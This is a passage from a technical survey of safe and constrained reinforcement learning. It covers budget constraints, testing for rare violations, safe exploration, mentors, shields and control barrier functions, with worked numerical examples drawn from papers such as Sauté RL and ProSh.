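A limit on average fuel use has no such jumps. A van limited to an average of 10 litres a day can do job A every day and job B on four days out of five, which earns €106 a day. If the average limit drops to 9.9 litres, the van does job B slightly less often and earns €105. This smoothness lets linear programming, a fast standard method, solve expected-cost problems. But the van cannot carry out either plan with a 10-litre tank, because doing both jobs in one day takes 11 litres.

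McMahan and Zhu prove that with two budgets, finding any policy that respects both is NP-hard, even one that earns little reward. For example, suppose a company must assign every job to one of two vans, each with its own tank of fuel. Deciding whether any assignment keeps both vans within their fuel is a known NP-hard problem.

NP-hardness results describe the worst case. Many large knapsack problems are easy in practice, and conventional optimisation software found the best schedules for *SafeOR-Gym* problems that the learning agents failed to solve. So NP-hardness probably explains little of those failures.

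### Adding the amount spent to the state

A planner can turn a budget problem into an ordinary MDP by adding the accumulated cost to the state. The van's state then consists of the next job on the list and the fuel used so far. The planner removes every action that could take the total over the budget, and any standard algorithm can solve the resulting MDP. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policy for this larger MDP is also the best policy for the original problem.

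The bounds on computing time and on the number of learning episodes both grow in proportion to the number of different cost totals that can occur at any one step. If every job uses a whole number of litres, a 10-litre tank allows only 11 totals. If the costs are arbitrary decimals, the number of totals can double with every step and reach 32,768 after 15 steps. In an experiment of that length, the exact method took about a minute.

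A zero-violation constraint permits only a total of zero, so the agent doesn't need to add a running total to the state. Having several such constraints doesn't make the problem harder either, because the agent can merge them into one by adding up their violations. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, finding a policy that avoids all violations is therefore no harder than solving an ordinary MDP with the same states. In practice, the problem is hard because there are so many states (10<sup>32</sup> for the fighter aircraft) and because the agent doesn't know which transitions are possible.

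Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the same idea with neural networks. Their agent observes z, the share of its budget that remains. In their experiments, z starts at 1 and changes at each step according to

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c(s_t,a_t)}{B},$$

where B is the budget. Once z is negative, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step in place of the usual reward. Since this changes only the environment, it works with any learning algorithm, and Sootla and colleagues tried it with five.

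Observing z mattered most in a task where the agent had to balance a double pendulum. Without it, the agent couldn't tell how much of its budget it had used, so it left some over and balanced the pendulum less well. Observing z also lets the same policy work with different budgets. An agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could work with a budget of 40 or 80 without retraining.

In theory, Sootla and colleagues' method guarantees with probability one that the budget is not exceeded only if the penalty for exceeding it is infinite. They used a finite penalty, usually 200 for the double pendulum. Raising it from 0 to 100 made exceeding the budget rarer, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more outliers again, which they attributed to numerical problems. On two navigation tasks with about 50 observed variables, a few test episodes exceeded the budget.

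All of these budgets were positive. With a budget of zero, the remaining budget would stay at zero until the first violation, so it would give the agent no warning. The method would then amount to a fixed penalty.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adapts budget tracking to limits on expected cost, for agents that learn from recorded data. After each step, the method subtracts that step's cost from the remaining budget and then corrects for chance. If the new state's expected future cost is higher than average, the budget rises by the difference, and if it is lower, the budget falls by the difference. Without randomness, the correction is zero and the method tracks an ordinary budget.

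### Approximate solutions

McMahan and Zhu limit the number of possible cost totals by rounding each cost down to a multiple of some small unit, so the planner slightly underestimates the total cost. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget, but it may exceed the budget by up to a chosen margin. Solving a 100-step problem took two seconds with a 10% margin and less than a thousandth of a second with a 100% margin.

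If the budget is hard, the planner can plan with a smaller one, so that any overspending stays within the real limit. For the van, that means planning with 9.9 litres when the tank holds 10. But the best possible reward may be much lower with the smaller budget, and then the guarantee covers only the €66 possible with 9.9 litres, not the €100 possible with 10. In random problems with 10 to 50 steps, the cautious and optimistic versions earned similar amounts even in the worst of ten trials, so such large differences were evidently uncommon there.

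For problems with one budget, McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, prevented rounding from causing budget violations by rounding only the rewards and leaving the costs exact. For a van with one tank of fuel, the planner computes the least fuel needed to reach each profit target, then picks the highest target that the tank can cover. Rounding may reduce profit slightly but can never cause the van to run out of fuel.

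If rewards are at most 1, the computing time grows as

$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

This running time is polynomial, which settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, but it is far from practical. With 100 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 1, the formula gives 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 300 million years at a billion per second. McMahan describes ways to speed up the method. It doesn't extend to two or more budgets or to chance constraints, which are NP-hard even to approximate.

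### Hard limits at every step

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) deals with limits that must hold at every step of every episode, including during training. Each transition in its model has a cost between 0 and 1 that must stay under a limit. Because the cost is graded, an agent can have room to spare even though no violation is allowed. For example, a driver who must never exceed 30 km/h and knows a safe way to drive at 25 km/h has a margin of 5 km/h. There would be no margin if the cost only recorded whether a violation occurred.

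The agent starts with a policy known to be safe and keeps a cautious upper estimate of the cost of every transition. Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It accepts an action only if no possible outcome would break the limit and every possible next state also has an acceptable action. This resembles computing the viability kernel, but with estimated costs instead of known ones. As the estimates improve, the algorithm accepts more actions, and bonuses in the estimated values lead the agent to explore the uncertain ones.

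With high probability, the agent never breaks the limit. Shi and colleagues also bound its regret, which is the total return it loses over K episodes compared with the best safe policy. The regret is at most about

$$\frac{m^{3/2} H^3 \sqrt{K}}{\Delta_c},$$

where m is the number of features that describe each transition. The margin Δ<sub>c</sub> is the gap between the limit and the highest cost of the known safe policy, minus an allowance for how much costs vary with chance. Because the regret grows with the square root of K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Halving the margin doubles the bound.

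They prove that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable, since every safe algorithm has a regret of at least about H/Δ<sub>c</sub>² once K is large enough. "Near-optimal" is generous, though, because they report that the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H²√m, which is more than 30,000 for a horizon of 100 and ten features.

The guarantee also requires a great deal of prior knowledge. The agent must know one safe policy and its costs, because otherwise even the first episode could break the limit. It must also know which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. The guarantee further assumes that transition probabilities and costs are linear functions of known features, and that rewards and later states change gradually as those features change. The agent must also be able to move gradually from the known safe action towards any other, which generally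 isn't possible with yes-or-no choices, such as those in batch scheduling.

### Testing for rare violations

Without such knowledge, engineers can still test a finished policy. If the policy violates its constraint in a share p of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes contain no violation is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

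$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the rate is below one in a million, engineers therefore need about three million episodes without a violation.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed | Time at one minute per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |

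Simulators can run many episodes in parallel, but the results apply to the real system only as far as the simulator matches it.

Tests in research papers are much smaller. Sootla and colleagues describe several of their policies as safe with probability one, based on 100 episodes for each of five training runs. Each run produced a different policy, so even if all 500 episodes had no violations, the 100 episodes for any one policy can't rule out a violation rate of up to 3%.

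A policy must be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true violation rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million episodes without a violation. A 90% chance requires a rate of about one in 28 million. If one violation occurs, supporting the same conclusion takes about 4.7 million episodes in total.

The calculation also assumes that the policy doesn't change during the test. Retraining produces a new policy, whose violation rate may be higher or lower, so the count has to start again. The agent on the chiller plants retrained every day, so it never ran the same policy for more than a day.

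## Learning without violations during training

Testing a finished policy is too late if the constraint must also hold during training. An agent learning by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful only after taking it, so without prior knowledge it can't rule out violations. Methods that do rule them out rely on knowledge from another source, such as an engineer's model, a safe starting policy or a human supervisor.

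### Two unfamiliar buttons

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons it has never seen. One leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). If the agent presses the left button with probability p, it ends up in Hell with probability p when the left button is the bad one, and with probability 1 − p when the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no rule for choosing can guarantee better than even odds. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the agent has no data before its first choice.

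Several kinds of knowledge or help change the situation:

| What the agent has | How it helps | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A policy known to be safe | The agent can follow it when in doubt | Finding out whether other actions are better |
| A constraint that changes smoothly | The agent can move outwards from safe actions in small steps | Abrupt changes, such as a cliff edge |
| A rough model with a limit on its error | The agent can reject any action that might fail | Establishing the limit |
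| A way to reset | No mistake is permanent | The violation still happens |
| A mentor | The agent can ask instead of trying | Someone has to know the answer and be available |

Most theory on exploration assumes that the environment can be reset or that the agent can recover from any error. Some guarantees measure the agent's performance only against what it could still achieve after its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent trapped in a permanently bad state then counts as successful, because no action it takes there can change the outcome.

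Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. They consider only policies from which the agent can recover, and they tested their method on a simulated exploration of Martian terrain. This restriction protects a rover from getting stuck in a crater, but a collision that the rover can drive away from would still count as safe.

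*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds a separate safety constraint and assumes it changes smoothly. Suppose a rover must avoid slopes steeper than 20 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. If the rover measures 10 degrees where it stands, every point within 2 metres is safe. It can drive there, measure again and extend the safe area, as long as it can always get back.

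### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn which actions are dangerous from someone who already knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proposes a model in which the agent can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. The agent aims to keep the total probability of a catastrophe low while asking less and less often.

The first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. This holds even when the mentor's action in one situation is a good guide to what to do in similar ones.

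The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour also follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples. It then asks the mentor mainly in unfamiliar situations. As the task gets longer, the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both shrink towards zero. However, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor.

The 2025 paper extends this to an agent that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible errors and no resets. The guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe a situation. By the paper's formula, halving the average loss per step takes 64 times as many steps with two numbers and about four million times as many with ten.

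### How many violations an agent must suffer

Without a mentor or a model, some violations are unavoidable, but their number can be finite. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) first considers an agent with a list of actions, some of which can cause damage. The agent drops an action the first time it causes damage, so each unsafe action can cause damage only once. An action that causes damage with probability μ is dropped after 1/μ tries on average, or 100 tries if the probability is 1%.

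Tolerating a small risk makes the problem harder. If a 10% chance of damage is acceptable, a single incident doesn't show that an action is too risky, so the agent has to estimate the action's damage rate. Suppose the agent may have at most a one in 20 chance of wrongly rejecting an action with a damage rate of 5% or less. Under Castellano and colleagues' formula, an action with a rate just above 10% can then take up to about 146 tries to detect, and would cause damage about 15 times during those tries.

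When damage can come later, the agent marks a combination of state and action as unsafe if it caused damage, or if it led to a state in which every action already has a mark. The marks spread backwards from the damage, much like the safety values of reachability methods. If the agent can sample any combination it likes, the expected number of samples until it has found all the unsafe ones is at most

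$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\log(SA+1),$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and L is the longest delay before damage can appear. With 100 states, 10 actions, ρ = 0.1 and L = 5, this is about 410,000 samples. At most 1,000 of them can cause damage, because each incident adds a mark and the agent never repeats a marked combination. That is fine for a simulated robot but not for a real one that breaks each time.

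The agent also can't tell when it has finished unless it knows ρ, because clean tries alone never prove that an action is safe.

Dropping unsafe actions keeps violations from accumulating indefinitely, as they do under ε-greedy exploration. In a small grid world in *Assured RL* (2020), the number of collisions levelled off for an agent that dropped these actions, while a standard agent kept hitting walls. Castellano and colleagues ran a larger test in which a simulated robot had to cross a room with an obstacle. An agent that already knew the unsafe actions reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while a standard agent reached it in 49 after 50,000 training episodes. However, finding the unsafe actions beforehand had taken a separate two million episodes.

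*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also confines violations to an initial phase. The agent first gathers data to find a safe policy, and after that every policy it runs is safe with high probability.

An agent that starts with a safe policy can avoid even this phase. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lets each update use up at most half of the estimated safety margin. If the margin is 8, the next policy keeps at least 4, and the one after that at least 2. A further term pushes the policy away from the limit when the margin gets small. With high probability, every policy the agent tries therefore satisfies the constraint.

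### Expanding a safe set step by step

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a method of this kind for continuous states and actions. The method needs a rough model of the system, a policy that is safe in a small region around a target state, and a limit on how abruptly the system's response can change.

A Gaussian process estimates the errors of the rough model. The Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. The uncertainty is small near existing data and grows with distance from them. For a suitable β, the true outcome lies within βσ of the prediction with high probability.

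The agent must stay in the region of attraction, the set of states from which its policy brings the system back to the target. The algorithm finds such a region with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like height in a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state with v ≤ c, the system can't leave that set. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

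1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. Find the largest c for which the policy lowers v throughout the region, even under the most pessimistic plausible prediction.
3. Within this region, list the actions whose worst plausible outcome also lies inside it.
4. Try the action on the list with the most uncertain outcome, using the policy to reach the right state first.
5. Add the result to the Gaussian process.

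Suppose c is 10 and β is 2. If the model predicts that an action leads to v = 9 with an uncertainty of 1, the worst plausible outcome is 11, so the agent is not allowed to try it. If measurements of similar actions then reduce the uncertainty to 0.4, the worst plausible outcome falls to 9.8, and the agent can try the action.

The safe region grows in a similar way. At a state just outside it, with v = 12, the policy might lead to v = 11 with an uncertainty of 1. The worst outcome is then 13, which is higher than 12, so the policy might fail to bring the system back. With an uncertainty of 0.3, the worst outcome is 11.6. Once the worst outcome is lower than the current v at every state up to v = 12, the agent can add all these states to the safe region without having visited them.

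Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an idealised version of their algorithm never leaves the region of attraction. They also prove that it eventually explores as much as is possible from its starting point with the given Lyapunov function. It cannot reach a safe area if it would have to cross an unsafe one to get there.

They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum once it tilted past a certain angle, and the rough model had too low a mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the safe region had grown considerably and the policy performed much better.

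This test used β = 2 instead of the larger value the theory requires, so the guarantee held for each state separately and not for all of them at once. The algorithm also checks the safe region on a grid, so it has the same scaling problem as grid-based reachability.

### Sampling many plausible models

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw several complete models of the system from a Gaussian process instead of using a grid. Each model is compatible with what the agent knows, and a new policy must satisfy the constraint in all of them, with a small margin. If at least one model is close enough to the real system, the policy is also safe on the real system.

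The agent also has to learn something new in each episode, so the policy must visit states and actions whose total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Exploration ends when no safe policy can do this. It can be proved that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every episode and the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach through safe changes.

The proof can require far more models than the 30 used in the experiments. The chance that a random model is close to the real system in every state variable falls exponentially with the number of variables. With illustrative values for the other quantities in the formula, 99% confidence takes about 100,000 models for two variables and more than two billion for four.

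The proof doesn't cover the sampling method used in the main experiments, but the tests in simulation still went well. On a pendulum swing-up task, all three ways of drawing models avoided violations in five training runs each. On a cart with a pole, two of them did, and the third had a small violation that could have come from a single bad run out of five.

Vignola and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres. Because the controls were delayed, the model received recent measurements and commands as well as the current state, 45 numbers in all. Gaussian processes become very slow with so much data, so the team used five neural networks instead, without a formal guarantee. The car learned for 75 episodes in each of three training runs, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

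| System | State variables | Starting knowledge | Constraint | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum, 2017 | 2 | Rough model, locally safe policy | Must not fall | None |
| Simulated pendulum, 2026 | 2 | Prior model | Limit on a cost based on speed | None |
| Simulated cart with pole, 2026 | 4 | Prior model and recorded data | Limit on a cost based on the cart's position | None with two sampling methods, small with a third |
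| Real race car, 2026 | 7 (45 model inputs) | 25,000 recorded steps under a safe policy | Limit on energy lost in collisions | Average within the limit, which allows light contact |

Only the 2017 test had a constraint that allowed no failures. In the later tests, the limit applied to the expected total cost of an episode, and the race car's limit was set to allow light contact with the tyres. The race car also needed about seven minutes of recorded driving by a safe policy before it could start. The method also needs someone to reset the system after each episode. Vignola and colleagues leave constraints that apply at every step to future work.

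Other methods for real robots let a second policy take over when the first proposes a risky action. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot learning to insert a USB plug succeeded 84% of the time after 175 minutes, compared with 69% for an earlier method with a similar safeguard. It also had fewer unsafe events during training, but still had some.

A safety filter can prevent more violations if engineers already have a reliable fallback. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a real cart-pole system this way in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, with a safe policy defined for every state. Such protection can slow learning, especially at the start (*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

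### Training in simulation

Most robotics teams avoid the problem by letting the agent fail in a simulator, where they can also make failures more frequent. In *SEA-Nav*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk through cluttered spaces by starting more of its episodes close to a collision, which gave it more practice in dangerous situations. Training took about an hour on one graphics card, and the policy then worked on the real robot without further learning.

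The drawback is that safety now depends on how well the simulator matches the world. Suppose the cart's simulated brakes can slow it at 5 m/s² but the real ones can only slow it at 4.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the simulated cart needs 10 m to stop and the real one needs 11.1 m. A policy that brakes 10.5 m from the wall never crashes in the simulator, but the real cart hits the wall at about 2.3 m/s. As with errors in a learned safety value, an agent rewarded for speed tends to exploit the mismatch.

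Engineers often train an agent on many simulators with different physical properties. If the simulated brakes range from 4 to 6 m/s² and the agent doesn't know which it has, it learns to brake 12.5 m before the wall. The real cart then stops in time, though it travels more slowly, but only because its true braking rate lies within the simulated range. On an icy floor, the rate might fall outside that range.

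Simulation also reduces the practical value of guarantees about training. If the first policy is safe, the method of Mestres and colleagues keeps violations below a set level throughout training, with high probability. They used it to train policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone in simulation, so the guarantee covered only simulated robots during training. Both policies then worked on the real machines straight away.

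### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning, which produced the data-centre cooling policy, avoids violations during training without a simulator because it learns from existing operating records. But careful operators rarely enter dangerous states, so their records contain little about those states.

Suppose the records come from a driver who always braked at least 20 m before the wall. They contain no example of braking at 12 m, which would have been safe, or at 9 m, which would not. A learning algorithm has to guess both outcomes from data on earlier braking. If it guesses optimistically, the cart may crash when first used. If it treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous, the cart drives much like the original driver. Records of crashes would help, but those crashes would already have happened during data collection.

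Zhu, Ying and Wei, in *Divide and Conquer*, propose SEVPO, an algorithm that treats safe and unsafe states separately. It first decides which states are safe, using deliberately pessimistic estimates of future cost. In safe states, it maximises reward within the constraint and stays fairly close to the recorded behaviour. In unsafe states, it ignores reward and looks for the lowest-cost way out. Earlier methods applied the same update in every state, which could impose requirements that no action could meet.

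SEVPO was tested on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which moved through changing surroundings after the algorithm had learned only from recorded data. Even the best available escape route may violate a constraint, though, and the algorithm can find a route only if the data include something like it.

### Human intervention

A person can also watch the robot and take over when something is about to go wrong. The robot doesn't ask before it acts, as it would with the mentor in the theory, so the person has to notice the danger in time. A supervisor who waits for clear evidence of a mistake will usually be too late. If the supervisor takes one second to react, a cart at 10 m/s travels another 10 m, so the supervisor has to decide to intervene 20 m from the wall, when the cart may still be behaving well.

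Supervision also takes a person's time throughout training, and people make mistakes. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) recorded operators guiding a robot as it hung up a decorative knot. The operators were consistent when picking up the knot but much less so in steps that required precision, where good guidance would help the robot most.

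Their algorithm, SiLRI, therefore keeps the robot close to the human's actions where those are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary. It reached a 90% success rate 18 minutes sooner than a leading earlier method, in at most half the time. However, the constraint is mainly meant to speed up learning. Letting the robot explore where humans are inconsistent makes sense for a delicate task but could be dangerous if errors in those states do harm.

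### When the constraint is unknown

The methods so far rely on someone being able to say what counts as a violation. Sometimes people recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it but can't state the exact limit. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the form of the rule is known but its numbers are not, as in "always stay at least p metres from the obstacle" with p unknown.

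The method starts with a few recorded runs that an expert has labelled as safe or unsafe. One algorithm searches for the values in a safety rule that best separate the two groups, and another trains a policy to obey that rule. The expert then labels new runs by this policy, and the process repeats. In simulated tests, the learned values came close to the true ones, and the policies did about as well as policies trained with the correct rule.

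But learning the limit accurately tends to require violations. Suppose the closest approach was 0.9 m in the safe runs and 0.6 m in an unsafe one. The true limit could be anywhere in between. If the algorithm estimates 0.7 m and passing closer saves time, the new policy will pass at about 0.7 m. If the expert calls this unsafe, the agent has broken the limit, and the algorithm has learned that it is higher than 0.7 m. An agent that must never break the limit has to stay at 0.9 m and may never learn whether it could pass closer.

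The assumed form of the rule can also be wrong. If the safe distance depends on speed, as it does for the cart, no single value of p works at every speed. A value large enough for high speeds keeps the robot needlessly far away when it is moving slowly, and a smaller value allows collisions at high speed.

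## Safety filters and the models they depend on

When engineers know the constraint and can model the system, they can add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes against the model and replaces it if necessary. The proof of safety then concerns only the filter, so it holds for any policy, even an untrained one. Filters come closer than any other method to guaranteeing a hard state constraint, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model.

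### Shields

A shield works from a finite model of the states, actions and possible transitions. Before training, a program marks every state that violates the constraint. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states are the model's viability kernel. While the agent acts, the shield allows an action only if all its possible next states are unmarked, and otherwise substitutes an allowed one.

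*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two strong properties of these classical shields. An agent that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

But the shield also blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If a robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping on any tile near a stairwell, the shield keeps it off all those tiles. In a noisy system, the shield may block most actions, so researchers often settle for limiting the probability of a violation.

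A limit on the probability of a violation over a whole episode is hard to enforce one action at a time. A common kind of probabilistic shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if the difference in risk is too large. Suppose the limit is 10% and the shield allows any action that adds at most 8 percentage points of risk. Two actions in a row that each add 8 points already exceed the limit, since 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%.

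Heck and colleagues prove that no shield for a probability limit can have both of the classical properties. Suppose a robot arrives at one of two doors with equal probability, and at each door it can be careful or reckless. Recklessness always ends in a violation. With a limit of 50%, the robot may be reckless at either door, but not at both. When the robot is reckless at the left door, the shield cannot check what the robot would have done at the right one. A safe shield therefore has to forbid recklessness at one of the doors in advance, which also blocks some policies that would have met the limit. With a limit of zero, the shield can forbid recklessness at both doors without blocking any policy that meets the limit.

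In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) keep risk from accumulating by giving the agent a risk budget, which starts at the permitted probability of a violation. With each action, the agent assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and no state may get less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

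Suppose the risk budget is 5%, and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. If the lowest achievable risk is 1% from A and 20% from B, the action needs a budget of at least 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, so the shield allows it. The agent can give the remaining 2.1 percentage points to A, which raises A's budget from 1% to about 3.3%.

The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training on all six simulated tasks, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent on most tasks, and much more slowly on two where the direct route led into lava and the agent had to find a way around. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also learned to respect the limits, but neither earned good rewards on every task.

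The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The shield's model left out the coins, which don't affect safety, but still had more than 100,000 states. The method also required the exact probability of every transition that matters for safety. A programmer can look these up in a game, but someone has to estimate them on a real machine.

### Shields that learn their model

A robot that hasn't slipped in 100 tries could still have a slipping probability as high as 3%, so a shield that assumes the probability is zero could allow too much risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a range for each probability and builds the shield for the worst values in the ranges. With high confidence, the agent then stays within its safety limit during and after training. More data narrow the ranges and make the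 shield less restrictive. However, the data have to come from earlier operation or a simulator, and the shield can't prevent violations during data collection.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) combined the two stages. The agent knows from the start which transitions are possible and estimates their probabilities while it learns. Every 1,000 episodes, the program computes a new shield from the latest estimates. In the standard version, the shield allows an action if, even under pessimistic estimates, the agent could still avoid a violation for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

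They ran each setting 100 times on five simulated tasks with up to 2,000 states. The number of steps the shield looked ahead mattered greatly in two of the tasks, Crossroads and Gravity. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In Gravity, it collects rewards at checkpoints close to a gravity well. The table shows the reward of the finished policy and the share of its episodes that were unsafe.

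| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.6 | 40% | 30.4 | 99% |
| 6 | 9.6 | 40% | 24.6 | 47% |
| 25 | 9.6 | 40% | 22.2 | 22% |
| 75 | 9.6 | 40% | 13.6 | 7% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0% | 8.3 | 4% |
| 200 | 5.1 | 0% | 1.2 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. In Gravity, a shield using the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.9, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The learned shield with 100 steps was about as safe, but its reward was less than half as large because it did not have the true probabilities.

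This is partly because a cautious shield treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous and blocks them, so the agent never collects the data that would show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues handled this by letting the agent's random exploratory actions, 5% of the total, bypass the shield. When these actions also had to pass the shield, the agent missed better routes in Gravity and one other task. Bypassing the shield is reasonable in simulation, but it gives up protection during training, which is a shield's main attraction. Across the five tasks, the finished policies were still unsafe in up to 8% of episodes.

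*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces ProSh, a shield that needs no model. A learned critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and the shield mixes the policy's choice with the action that has the lowest estimate. If the budget is 0.5 and a high-reward action has a cost of 1, the agent may take it half the time, whereas a classical shield would block it altogether. Mixing actions this way suits a limit on expected cost.

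ProSh's guarantee depends on the critic's largest error, Δ. Expected cost stays below the budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, a budget of 10 guarantees only an expected cost below 30. In practice, ProSh's mean cost mostly stayed within the budget, including during training, on six *Safety Gymnasium* tasks with budgets of 5 or 10 and three training runs each. A version of PPO that tracks its remaining budget was safer on the two Goal tasks but got almost no reward on them. The guarantee and these results concern average costs, so ProSh is a soft-constraint method despite its name.

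### Control barrier functions

Robots move through a continuous space, so listing their states isn't practical. A control barrier function, h, instead measures how far the system is from a violation. It is positive in safe states and negative in violation, the opposite of the sign convention used for reachability above. The filter allows an action only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h,$$

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

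Suppose a vehicle's speed v can be commanded directly and the vehicle is a distance d from a wall. With h = d, the distance shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha d.$$

With α = 1 per second, the vehicle may drive at up to 10 m/s when it is 10 m from the wall, 5 m/s at 5 m, and 1 m/s at 1 m. If the policy outputs 8 m/s at 5 m, the filter reduces it to 5 m/s. The vehicle keeps getting closer to the wall but never touches it.

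In two or three dimensions, the filter picks the allowed velocity closest to the one the policy proposed. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a formula for this, which avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{\max(0,\; -\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v)}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\,\nabla h.$$

The gradient ∇h points away from the obstacle. If a robot has 2 m of clearance and the policy outputs a velocity of 3 m/s forwards and 1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the forward speed to 2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

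A computer updates the speed only at intervals, so α must not be too large for the time step. With α = 20 and ten updates a second, the filter could allow a vehicle 1 m from the wall to drive at 20 m/s, and the vehicle would cover 2 m before the next update. Yang and colleagues prove that the continuous formula works in discrete steps of length Δt if αΔt is at most 1, apart from an error that comes from the curvature of h and vanishes as the steps get shorter.

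Some model errors do more harm than others. If the vehicle always drives 10% faster than commanded, it still slows down as it approaches the wall and never reaches it. But if a slope makes it drift forwards at 0.2 m/s regardless of the command, it hits the wall at about that speed. The filter can prevent this by subtracting 0.2 m/s from the permitted speed, provided someone knows that the drift is never larger.

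When noise is unbounded, a safety filter can give only a probabilistic guarantee. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, use a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average. If B starts at 0.02, the chance that it ever reaches 1, and so the chance of a violation, is at most 2%. They learn both B and the model it relies on from data, so they offer no deterministic guarantee. They also assume smooth motion, which rules out systems with impacts, such as walking robots, whose feet strike the ground.

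### When the brakes are too weak

The barrier condition can require more braking than a real vehicle can provide. A vehicle approaching the wall at the maximum speed allowed by v ≤ αd must decelerate at α²d to stay within the limit. With α = 1 and 20 m to go, the filter permits 20 m/s, but the vehicle must then decelerate at 20 m/s². If its brakes can provide only 5 m/s², no available action satisfies the condition, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 14 m/s even with full braking.

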